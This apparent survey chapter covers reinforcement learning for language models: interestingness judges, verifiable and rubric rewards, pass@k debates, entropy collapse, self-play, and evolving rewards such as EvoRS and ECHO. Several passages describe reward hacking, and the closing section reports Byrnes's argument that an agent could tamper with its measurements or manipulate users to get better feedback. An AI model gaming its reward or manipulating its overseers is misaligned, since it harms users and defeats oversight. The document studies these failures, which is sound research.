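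The Crafter result shows that a language model can recognise near-duplicates, which is useful but much easier than recognising a promising new idea. The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the model did nearly as well as a judge programmed with their choices. The kitchen is closer to an open-ended setting, but the version without a language model drew its new tasks at random, and most were too hard. OMNI's advantage there may therefore come largely from proposing tasks the agent could manage, rather than from better judgement about which tasks are interesting.

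A language model might also detect the beginnings of a skill before the success rate rises. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to peel an egg. The agent may fail for so long that its measured progress is zero, but a language model could suggest more practice because the agent can already handle delicate objects. Their results on this are preliminary.

### Tasks written as code

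OMNI's kitchen still limited what the agent could do. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, have a language model write the environment too. The system works in a loop:

1. It picks a task from its archive and finds similar ones, including some that agents failed.
2. A language model proposes a new task and writes code for the simulated world, the reward function and a separate test of success.
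3. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already solved.
5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model revises the task, and after several failures the archive records it as failed.

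In one run with a simulated robot, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both. An agent learned to cross that one too. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not include pushing. Agents solved 16 tasks in that run and failed six.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that kept the archive but did not judge whether tasks were interesting. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks. Its agents also solved more new tasks that a language model considered interesting, and the number of these tasks kept rising until the runs ended.

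The count favours the full system because it measures something that only the full system was designed to produce. The test of variety doesn't rely on a model to judge what is interesting, but it was run without training any agents, on the assumption that they would succeed at every task. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the automatic test of success 72.7% of the time, so some of the recorded successes may not be real. Each task also had its own specialist agent, so the growth was in the collection of tasks and policies. Faldor and colleagues say they offer no evidence that an agent trained on one task can do others.

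### Who checks the judge's taste

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. A task generator trained against such a model might learn to produce tasks that the model rates highly but people find pointless. The agent would then spend its time on the wrong tasks, even if the reward for each task were perfectly accurate.

A judge can also be too narrow even if nothing is exploiting it. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how people and language models rated the interestingness of mathematics problems. The models' ratings partly matched people's, but only one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, came close to reproducing the range of human opinion.

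That range matters because nobody knows which dull-looking task will turn out to be a stepping stone. When people disagree, somebody may pursue a problem that most others find boring. If one model makes every choice and cuts the chance of picking a task it labels boring a thousandfold, hardly any agent will try that task. Similarly, Hegelich and colleagues argue that agents in a group stop giving each other new information when their values converge. Systems that rely on the same judge could have this problem even if each keeps a varied archive.

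Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback, much as developers already use people's ratings to train language models. This would help more when people can tell whether a task is worth learning, such as laying one more pattern of floor tiles, than when nobody yet understands a skill's use. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge might learn to look beyond past human tastes by drawing on a growing archive of discoveries, but they haven't tested this.

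## Language models and the limits set by their rewards

The language models that choose interesting tasks for other agents also learn from rewards, and the form of those rewards limits what they learn. A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers then improve it through post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward usually comes only after the full answer.

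### Where the rewards come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method suits almost any request. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that for many reasoning tasks, a program can check the result, which provides a verifiable reward.

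The reward may be all-or-nothing or allow partial credit. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA gave a maths answer 1 point if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, but scored a computer program by the fraction of tests it passed. For a task with no single right answer, such as designing a web page, developers can write a rubric, a list of requirements that a person or another language model checks one by one.

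A reward can reinforce only what it measures. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers was not enough to make models write reasoning that influenced their answers or let a reader verify those answers. The researchers measured this influence by cutting the reasoning short and seeing how much the models' answers changed.

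### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human ratings limit an agent's performance. When experts rate a cake recipe by reading it, their ratings depend on how they expect the cake to taste. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. If the experts underrate an unusual recipe that would make a better cake, an agent trained on their ratings will avoid it. Silver and Sutton recommend grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts and which users could adjust over time. People can still provide a grounded reward, for example by rating the cake after eating it.

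AlphaProof is a DeepMind program that learned to prove theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. The checker accepts any valid proof, even one that looks strange to a mathematician.

Silver and Sutton's word "impenetrable" is too strong for the ceiling that human ratings place on an agent's performance. Their argument is right about raters who would confidently choose the worse option. But the ceiling is the best answer that people can recognise, which may be far better than the best they can produce. Many mathematicians, for example, can check a proof they could never have found. People can also raise the ceiling by testing an answer before they rate it.

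Verifiable rewards don't always avoid the ceiling either. If the check compares the model's answer with a known one, the model can discover a new method but gets no reward for solving a problem that nobody has solved. A proof checker or a laboratory test can reward a solution that nobody knew before. Other grounded rewards may come too late to be useful. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent that works on global warming, but one of the agent's ideas could take decades to affect them measurably.

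### When every attempt fails

With a right-or-wrong reward, a model learns only from problems that it sometimes gets right. The training algorithm GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out the calculation, in which answer i gets the training signal

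Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the group contains 16 answers. All 16 fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain a success. If exactly one answer is right, the right answer gets a signal of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

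The signal is also zero when all 16 answers are right. The model therefore stops learning from a fixed set of problems once it has mastered the ones it can solve, even if it has never solved the rest. Cai and colleagues point out that the unsolved problems are the ones that most require new ways of reasoning.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether a more detailed reward removes this limit. They trained a model on one AIME competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model found the answer in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit from a second language model for steps towards the solution raised it to 92.2%.

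Because the researchers changed only the reward, this is unusually direct evidence that the form of a reward can hold a model back. But they trained and tested the model on the same problem, and they had to know the solution to decide which steps deserved credit. Also, a version of the model that they had first trained to avoid the right answer earned more and more partial credit under the detailed reward but never solved the problem.

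Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. In a simpler experiment, models had to reproduce a film quotation exactly, and the detailed reward depended on how many characters they would have to change to match it. With this reward, a small model's success rate rose from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for the all-or-nothing reward. But a version that had already learned the quotation did worse with the detailed reward, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

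### New abilities or better odds

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, people can disagree about whether it has the ability to solve it. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The model with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%. It would very likely solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, but it would learn nothing from 85% of its training groups.

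Average pass@k over many problems can fall while average pass@1 rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10% and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes the model always solve one problem and never solve the other, its average pass@1 rises to 50% and its average pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when each had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256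 fell. On AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ways of reasoning.

Allowing many attempts also gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers. On a set of easier school problems, the base model found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. Base models also came out ahead in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test.

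The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. A pupil who gets a type of problem right once in 256 tries hasn't mastered it, and a higher pass@1 helps anyone who needs one reliable answer. Making a rare success dependable could reasonably count as development. But if training can do only that, it will eventually run out of rare successes in the base model to turn into skills.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. Distillation raised pass@k well above the base model's, so the network could hold more skills than reinforcement learning had given it.

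Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a Qwen model specialised in maths can improve at maths when its rewards are random, provided it is trained on a narrow set of maths problems. Random rewards fall most often on the answers a model already tends to give, so they reinforce those tendencies. When the researchers tried this with another model, OLMo 3, its score on school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%.

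### Longer training and falling variety

In the ProRL project (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and argued that it could then solve some problems its starting model missed even after many attempts. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the model practised on 136,000 problems, including maths, programming and logic puzzles, in eight successive runs. A penalty kept it close to a reference copy of itself, and the researchers periodically replaced this copy with a newer one so that the penalty wouldn't stop the model from changing. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains alone can't settle the dispute, since Yue and colleagues also found higher first-attempt scores.

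*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 training steps. When the stalled model was trained further with 512 sampled answers per problem instead of 16, its maths scores rose again, while further training with 16 answers made them worse. If the model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, compared with 40% for a group of 512. The plateau was therefore at least partly due to how the model searched.

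Their analysis also suggests how training can make a model lose abilities. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so making the correct answers in a group more likely can take probability away from correct answers outside the group. In their simulation, this loss disappeared when the groups were large enough.

Researchers can track the loss of variety through a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they did something to preserve it, and that performance then levelled off. According to a 2025 summary of the paper, the first twelfth of training used up 73% of the entropy and brought 76% of the improvement. Performance R and entropy H fitted the equation

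R = −aeᴴ + b

where a and b are constants. For example, if a is 10 and b is 60, lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 33 to 44. Lowering it all the way to 0 raises the score only to 50, and the model then always writes the same answer and has no variety left to trade for a higher score.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for the plateau. For a common type of policy, the gradient that drives learning is at most twice the entropy, so learning has to slow down as the entropy approaches zero.

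Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens that already had a high probability. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using the method, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better of two versions scored an average of 52.2% in maths, compared with 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.6%, compared with 38.6%. The improvement came from changing how the model is updated, so the ceiling in the equation is set by the ordinary learning method, not by the reward.

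Variety alone doesn't guarantee progress. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's answers as varied as its base model's by sampling them more randomly, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a run that kept its entropy while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, and others that improved usefully with low entropy.

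### Evidence from 2026

The loss of coverage also affects agents that use tools. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The base models received simple instructions and a more forgiving way to call tools. For Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, the share of shopping tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 87.6% before post-training to 56% afterwards, while the share solved every time rose from 0% to 26%.

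The large base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while a 4-billion-parameter model had not done so after 128. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so can lose more of them in post-training. Their results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because companies combine reinforcement learning with other kinds of post-training and don't fully disclose their methods.

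The best evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can add abilities comes from an experiment with a small artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. If the rules allow the model to replace ae with c and bc with a, it can shorten bae to bc and then to a. During reinforcement learning, a correctly formatted answer earned 1 point if it ended in the right symbol and 0 otherwise. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution exceeded the model's 256-token limit, so the model had to find a shortcut.

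Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems but none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, such as by turning "bae" into "a" in one step, and it reused these combinations on new problems. The combinations had not appeared as single steps in its pre-training.

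A method that copies successful answers and discards failures levelled off earlier than GRPO. A successful answer can contain invalid steps, and copying it reinforces them too. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures. A similar experiment with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, also produced solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024 attempts.

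These models combined rules they already knew, and 60% of the artificial-language training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, so the models could earn rewards from the start. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex abilities by making a model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already do. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 63% of the time, it completes all ten in about 1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all ten in about 35%.

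A model that lacks the component skills for a problem may need outside help. Cai and colleagues gave models 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of their abilities. In each of three rounds, they trained the models on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The reward alone can't explain the whole gain, because the worked solutions supplied new information.

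*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's state beforehand. This fits most of the evidence. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning to earlier versions of a model, saved during pre-training, improved both pass@1 and pass@32. A model has more coverage to lose if it already solves most problems some of the time.

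### Open mathematical problems

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These successes show that AI systems can do more than repeat known mathematics.

Results from the systems that solved these problems don't show how much the reward contributed, because those systems differ from the models in most pass@k experiments in size, training data, tools and computing time. A system that can make many attempts and check them may succeed with an idea that its model produces very rarely. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with different rewards, then test them and the base model with the same tools and computing time.

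### Models that write their own exercises

Since a fixed set of problems eventually provides no signal, some systems have a model write new ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one language model to both propose and solve programming exercises. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of these from the other two. For example, it might see a program and its output and look for an input that produces it. The system checks the answer by running the code, so nobody has to supply solutions.

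The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s over several attempts:

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

An exercise that the solver gets right half the time earns the proposer 0.5, and one that it gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875. As the solver improves at an exercise, the reward for proposing it falls, so the proposer has to find harder ones. This resembles a reward for learning progress but is easier to calculate, because the system doesn't have to measure how much the solver learns. But an exercise can earn a high reward without teaching much. It might be hard only because it involves tedious arithmetic, or the solver might succeed occasionally by luck.

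The method raised the average scores of programming models by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Average maths scores also rose, by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for a programming model of the same size, although all the exercises involved code. Zhao and colleagues report that their system beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points. The results show that a model can supply its own practice material, but not that it can keep improving indefinitely.

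R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses separate copies of a model to write and solve maths problems. It has no outside check, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the main part of the problem-writer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

which is highest when half the answers agree. This improved one 4-billion-parameter model's maths scores by about 6.5 points. But as the problems became harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly learning from mistakes. Running code avoids this problem, although it can't tell whether an exercise was worth doing.

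Later systems apply the idea to other kinds of work. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions for a solver that can search for information neither of them already has. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing. But a judge that learns alongside the solver could come to share its mistakes.

### Rewards for work without a checkable answer

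Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used rubrics to train a model to build interactive web applications. People wrote the rubrics with help from a language model, listing what each application should do, such as opening a panel after a click. An application in the wrong format or with faulty code earns 0, and one that would fail when it runs earns 0.1. An application that passes these checks earns

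R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for the requirements it fails to meet, capped just below 1. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.25, for example, leave a reward of 0.72. The model can therefore learn from a group in which no application is perfect, as long as some are better than others.

The system also identifies which parts of the code probably caused each failure. If an application scores below its group's average, those parts count three times as much as usual in the update, and related code counts 1.5 times as much. If it scores above average, the suspect parts keep their usual weight and the rest counts 1.2 times as much, so training puts less emphasis on the mistakes in a good answer.

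With this method, the model's pass rate on the MiniAppBench test rose from about 27% to 41%, and its score on ArtifactsBench rose by 4.48 points to 76.19. Jin and colleagues changed both the reward and how it guided updates, so these gains don't measure the benefit of the rubric alone.

A rubric also brings back the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. An application that meets every requirement earns the maximum of 1, and a useful feature nobody listed earns nothing extra. The judge in this system infers an application's behaviour from its code. A more grounded reward could depend on whether people who tried the application managed to do what they wanted with it.

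## Rewards that change during training

When a model meets every requirement in a rubric, its developers can add harder ones. Changing the reward can restart progress, close a loophole that an agent has found or give it a new goal. But the agent then has to learn while the reward changes, and a person or program has to decide what each change should be.

### A reward that users can tune

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose a reward that changes during training. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes their paper as an excerpt from the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*.

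An agent could learn to increase any one measurable quantity, such as profit or exam results, but a general assistant has to serve whatever goal its user has. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network. Its input is the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and its output is a single number, the reward. The scheme has two levels:

- At the lower level, the network selects and combines measurements that suit the user's goal, and the agent learns to increase the result. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
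- At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 25 points, and a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 18, so the agent encourages the first kind of day. The user reports being exhausted, and the network changes until an hour of sleep earns 4 points. The first kind of day now earns 40 points and the second earns 42, so the agent should start encouraging the second.

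User satisfaction remains the goal throughout training, and only the reward that the agent uses to pursue it changes. Singh and colleagues made a similar distinction between fitness and reward. With this approach, a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning, since the agent can count steps all day while the user might rate it once a week.

New goals come from the user, so the scheme keeps an agent learning only while people keep asking for new things. Silver and Sutton present it as a sketch of one possible approach. The closest experiments use language models and test only parts of it.

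### Rewriting the scoring system

In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one AI system rewrites another's reward during training. The tasks are creative and have no checkable answer, and a language model scores each response against a rubric.

A fixed reward can stop distinguishing usefully between responses as they improve, but how soon depends on the scoring method. In one study, researchers took responses from before and after training with fixed rubrics and scored them in two ways. With a checklist, the share of prompts for which all responses got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. GRPO gets no training signal from those prompts. With a continuous scale, that share fell from 50% to 34%.

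EvoRS starts with a single rubric and a continuous scale. Every five training steps, a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores. It looks for responses that score highly through tricks, new faults that the rubric misses, and scores too close together for the policy to learn much from them. It then proposes several changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the formula that combines the scores.

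The system tests each proposal by rescoring the same recent responses, typically four to each of 12 prompts. It adopts the change that best fixes the fault without lowering the scores of good responses or narrowing the spread of scores. If no proposal improves the reward, the system leaves it unchanged.

In one writing run, responses with unfilled placeholders and word-count labels were still scoring highly. EvoRS added a second score, so that

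final reward = quality score × penalty score

where the penalty score is at most 1. A response with a quality score of 0.8 and a penalty score of 0.5 now earned only 0.4. Changing the method of scoring can matter as much as changing the criteria. On 20 responses that included invented evidence or similar tricks, a checklist gave an average of 0.96, a continuous scale 0.71 and a method that deducts points for flaws 0.42.

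The table compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter model after 120 training steps. Three language models not used in the training judged the quality of each response without being shown which method produced it.

| Reward during training | Writing quality | Writing with reward-hacking patterns | Role-play quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per type of task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 |
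| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 6.0% | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final scoring system, used from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 |

In role-play, both fixed rubrics left the model slightly worse than before training, while EvoRS improved it by 4.8 points. EvoRS also did better on a measure that doesn't depend on any judge, the share of repeated sentences in the model's dialogue. That share was 7.0% before training, 15.8% after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt, and 1.1% after training with EvoRS.

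The fifth row is the best evidence that changing the reward during training helped. A model trained from the beginning on EvoRS's final scoring system scored slightly lower on role-play than the starting model, so the benefit didn't come simply from finding a better reward. However, the reported uncertainty covers differences between test cases, not between repeated training runs.

The evidence for writing is much weaker. EvoRS beat the fixed rubric for each prompt on 502 test cases and lost on 463, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the three judges rated its writing only 0.2 points above the starting model's. Using the final scoring system from the start also led to slightly fewer hacking patterns than letting the system evolve. With EvoRS, the overall role-play score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose by 1.8 points, but the model got worse at two of the four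 aspects of role-play.

Many proposed changes were bad. A stricter penalty for padding narrowed the range of scores. Another penalty, meant to catch text that mixed writing systems, also penalised ordinary technical responses. A third change gave full marks whenever the scorer returned an empty list of flaws. The test on recent responses exposed all three faults.

### A critic that learns alongside the agent

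In Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *No More Stale Feedback*, the task's score stays fixed while the advice changes. Their system, ECHO, trains an agent together with a critic, which here means a language model that comments on the agent's attempts. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" more often means a value function.) Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a fixed evaluator gives it a score between 0 and 1.
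2. The critic reads the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The agent tries the task again eight times, once with each critique.
4. The agent learns from the new scores, and the critic learns from how much each critique raised the score.

If s₀ is the first score and s₁ the second, the critic's reward is

r = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)]

with η (eta) set to 0.1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The idea is that the last mistakes are harder to find, so correcting them should count for more. The formula also adds up consistently. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.41 and from 0.9 to 1 earns 0.69, which together equal the 1.10 for going from 0.8 to 1 at once. A critique that lowers a score loses the critic as much as the reverse change would earn.

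GRPO weakens this effect because it compares the eight critiques of the same attempt and rescales their rewards. If half the critiques lead to a score of 0.95 and half to 0.90, the signals are +1 and −1, just as they would be for 0.15 and 0.10. The logarithm changes the signals only when a group contains at least three different scores. With equal numbers of 0.90, 0.95 and 1, a simple difference in scores gives signals of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while the logarithm gives −1.15, −0.14 and 1.29, which favours perfect results slightly.

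The table shows scores out of 100 for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, household chores, science experiments and answering questions by searching.

| Training method | Shopping | Chores | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
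| ECHO with a simple difference as the critic's reward | 86.7 | – | 78.6 | – |

ECHO beat ordinary GRPO on all four tasks, and did so again with a 7-billion-parameter agent. It took 11% to 25% more training time. With a frozen critic, the smaller agent did worse on chores and science than with no critic. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated advice misled it. The details of the critic's reward also matter, since ECHO scored just below GRPO on science without the logarithm.

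The researchers attribute the frozen critic's failure to its advice going out of date. But a critic that stays frozen throughout training also never learns the task, and the comparison doesn't separate the two problems. Freezing a critic halfway through training would be a better test. Still, some evidence suggests that advice goes out of date. On the shopping task, the agent with the frozen critic started well and then slowed down. Over the same training, the share of the learning critic's comments that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%, while the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%.

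The critiques themselves helped, not just the extra attempts. Late in training, a second attempt at the shopping task raised the score by an average of 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 points without one.

### How a moving reward can destabilise learning

ECHO's fixed score gives the agent and critic a stable target. If the reward changes during training, learning can go wrong in several ways.

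One problem with changing rewards is that value estimates go out of date. Suppose the fitness agent has learned that a hard day is worth 25 points and a balanced day 18. The user's feedback then changes the true values to 40 and 42. If the agent always chooses the day with the higher estimate, it keeps encouraging hard days, and its estimate for them climbs towards 40, while its estimate for balanced days stays at 18 because it never tries one. In effect, the agent is still maximising the old reward, and the mistake is hard to notice because its score is rising.

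Exploration would solve that problem, but estimates also lag behind a reward that keeps changing. If each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way to the latest reward, and the reward rises by c per update, the estimate ends up about c/α behind. With α = 0.1, the lag is 10 points if the reward rises by 1 point per update, and 1 point if it rises by 0.1. EvoRS avoids this lag because it uses GRPO, which has no value function and instead compares new responses with each other, all scored by the same version of the reward.

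The agent and the judge can also reinforce each other's errors. Suppose a judge slightly overrates essays that contain many statistics, so the agent adds more of them. If the developers then retrain the judge with the highest-scoring recent essays as examples of good writing, the judge will overrate statistics even more. The agent then adds still more, and the essays fit the judge's preferences more closely while getting worse. R-Zero had a version of this problem, with its solver increasingly trained on its own wrong answers.

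A changing reward can also make an agent forget old skills. If the user switches from fitness to Spanish, the updates that improve the agent's Spanish teaching may alter network weights it used for fitness coaching, and nothing in the new reward corrects the damage. When the user returns to fitness, the agent may have to relearn fitness coaching from the start. Neither EvoRS nor ECHO tested this by bringing back an earlier reward. A fixed reward can erode abilities too. In Li, Chen and colleagues' role-play experiment, training with a fixed rubric for each prompt raised two aspects of quality by 1.6 and 2.0 points but lowered the other two by 2.4 and 4.8.

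Finally, scores from different stages of training stop being comparable. When EvoRS reworded its role-play criteria, the average score for the same responses rose from 0.631 to 0.639. A designer who looked only at the training score would have mistaken this for progress. A stricter rule could also make a real improvement look like a decline.

### Which safeguards have evidence

The lag calculation suggests that slow updates should help, but the experiments give little support for any particular pace. EvoRS always waited five steps between possible changes and left other schedules for later work. ECHO updated its critic at every step and still did better than with a frozen one.

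The evidence is better for testing each change before adopting it. When Li, Chen and colleagues stopped EvoRS from comparing candidate rewards, its role-play score fell by 3.2 points, and the share of writing with hacking patterns rose from 6.5% to 10.8%. The writing quality score barely moved, so it would not have revealed the extra hacking. When EvoRS had to adopt a change even if none was an improvement, its role-play score fell by 1.8 points. EvoRS also limits the size of changes and protects its main criteria to keep the objective from swinging back and forth, but the researchers didn't test these safeguards separately.

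A fixed outer measure makes scores comparable over time, and it can keep an agent and a judge from drifting away together. ECHO has such a measure and R-Zero doesn't, which fits the difference in their results, although the two systems differ in many other ways. But the measure has to be right, and Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may learn to exploit a biased evaluator's flaws and teach the agent to do the same.

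Held-out judges, which are not used in training, can show when the reward and real quality diverge. In the role-play experiment, they scored the models trained on fixed rubrics lower than the starting model. But such judges may miss the same flaws as the scorer if they are also language models. To check the count of hacking patterns, people labelled 60 responses, and their majority verdict matched two automatic auditors in about nine cases out of ten. People agreed less with the language models about which responses were better, matching them on 71% of pairs from 20 groups of writing samples, where guessing would give 50%.

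Held-out judges also can't undo damage they find at the end of training. If developers consult the judges whenever they change the reward, the agent indirectly trains on the judges' opinions, so the judges are no longer held out.

### Influencing the feedback

These safeguards work only if the agent doesn't interfere with them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would gain by interfering. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future agents will learn mostly from experience, but thinks the adaptable reward they propose would make such agents dangerous.

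At the lower level, the agent could raise the fitness measurements without improving the user's health. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise all day. Feedback at the upper level is supposed to correct this, but the agent could also get better feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user.

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver considers an agent that makes far too many paperclips. Silver says that if the agent's overall goal were human well-being and it understood people's distress, it would change what it was optimising once its actions started to upset them. Silver adds that making this safe needs much more research. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are measurements too, and an agent could suppress the signs without relieving the distress.

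Byrnes does not think the second level of learning helps either. Suppose the network can put different weights on 100 measurements. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, the method for choosing among them makes no difference. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". The conclusion follows if every combination is that dangerous, but Byrnes supports this premise with examples and a challenge to propose a safe reward, not with a proof.

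An agent that can influence its feedback can sometimes gain by displeasing the user. In the fitness example, the user's complaint raised the best possible daily reward from 25 to 42 points. An agent that anticipated this increase would have a reason to exhaust the user and provoke the complaint. The designer could prevent this by rescaling the rewards so that the best possible day always earned the same amount. But the agent could still gain from steering the user towards goals that were easy to meet.

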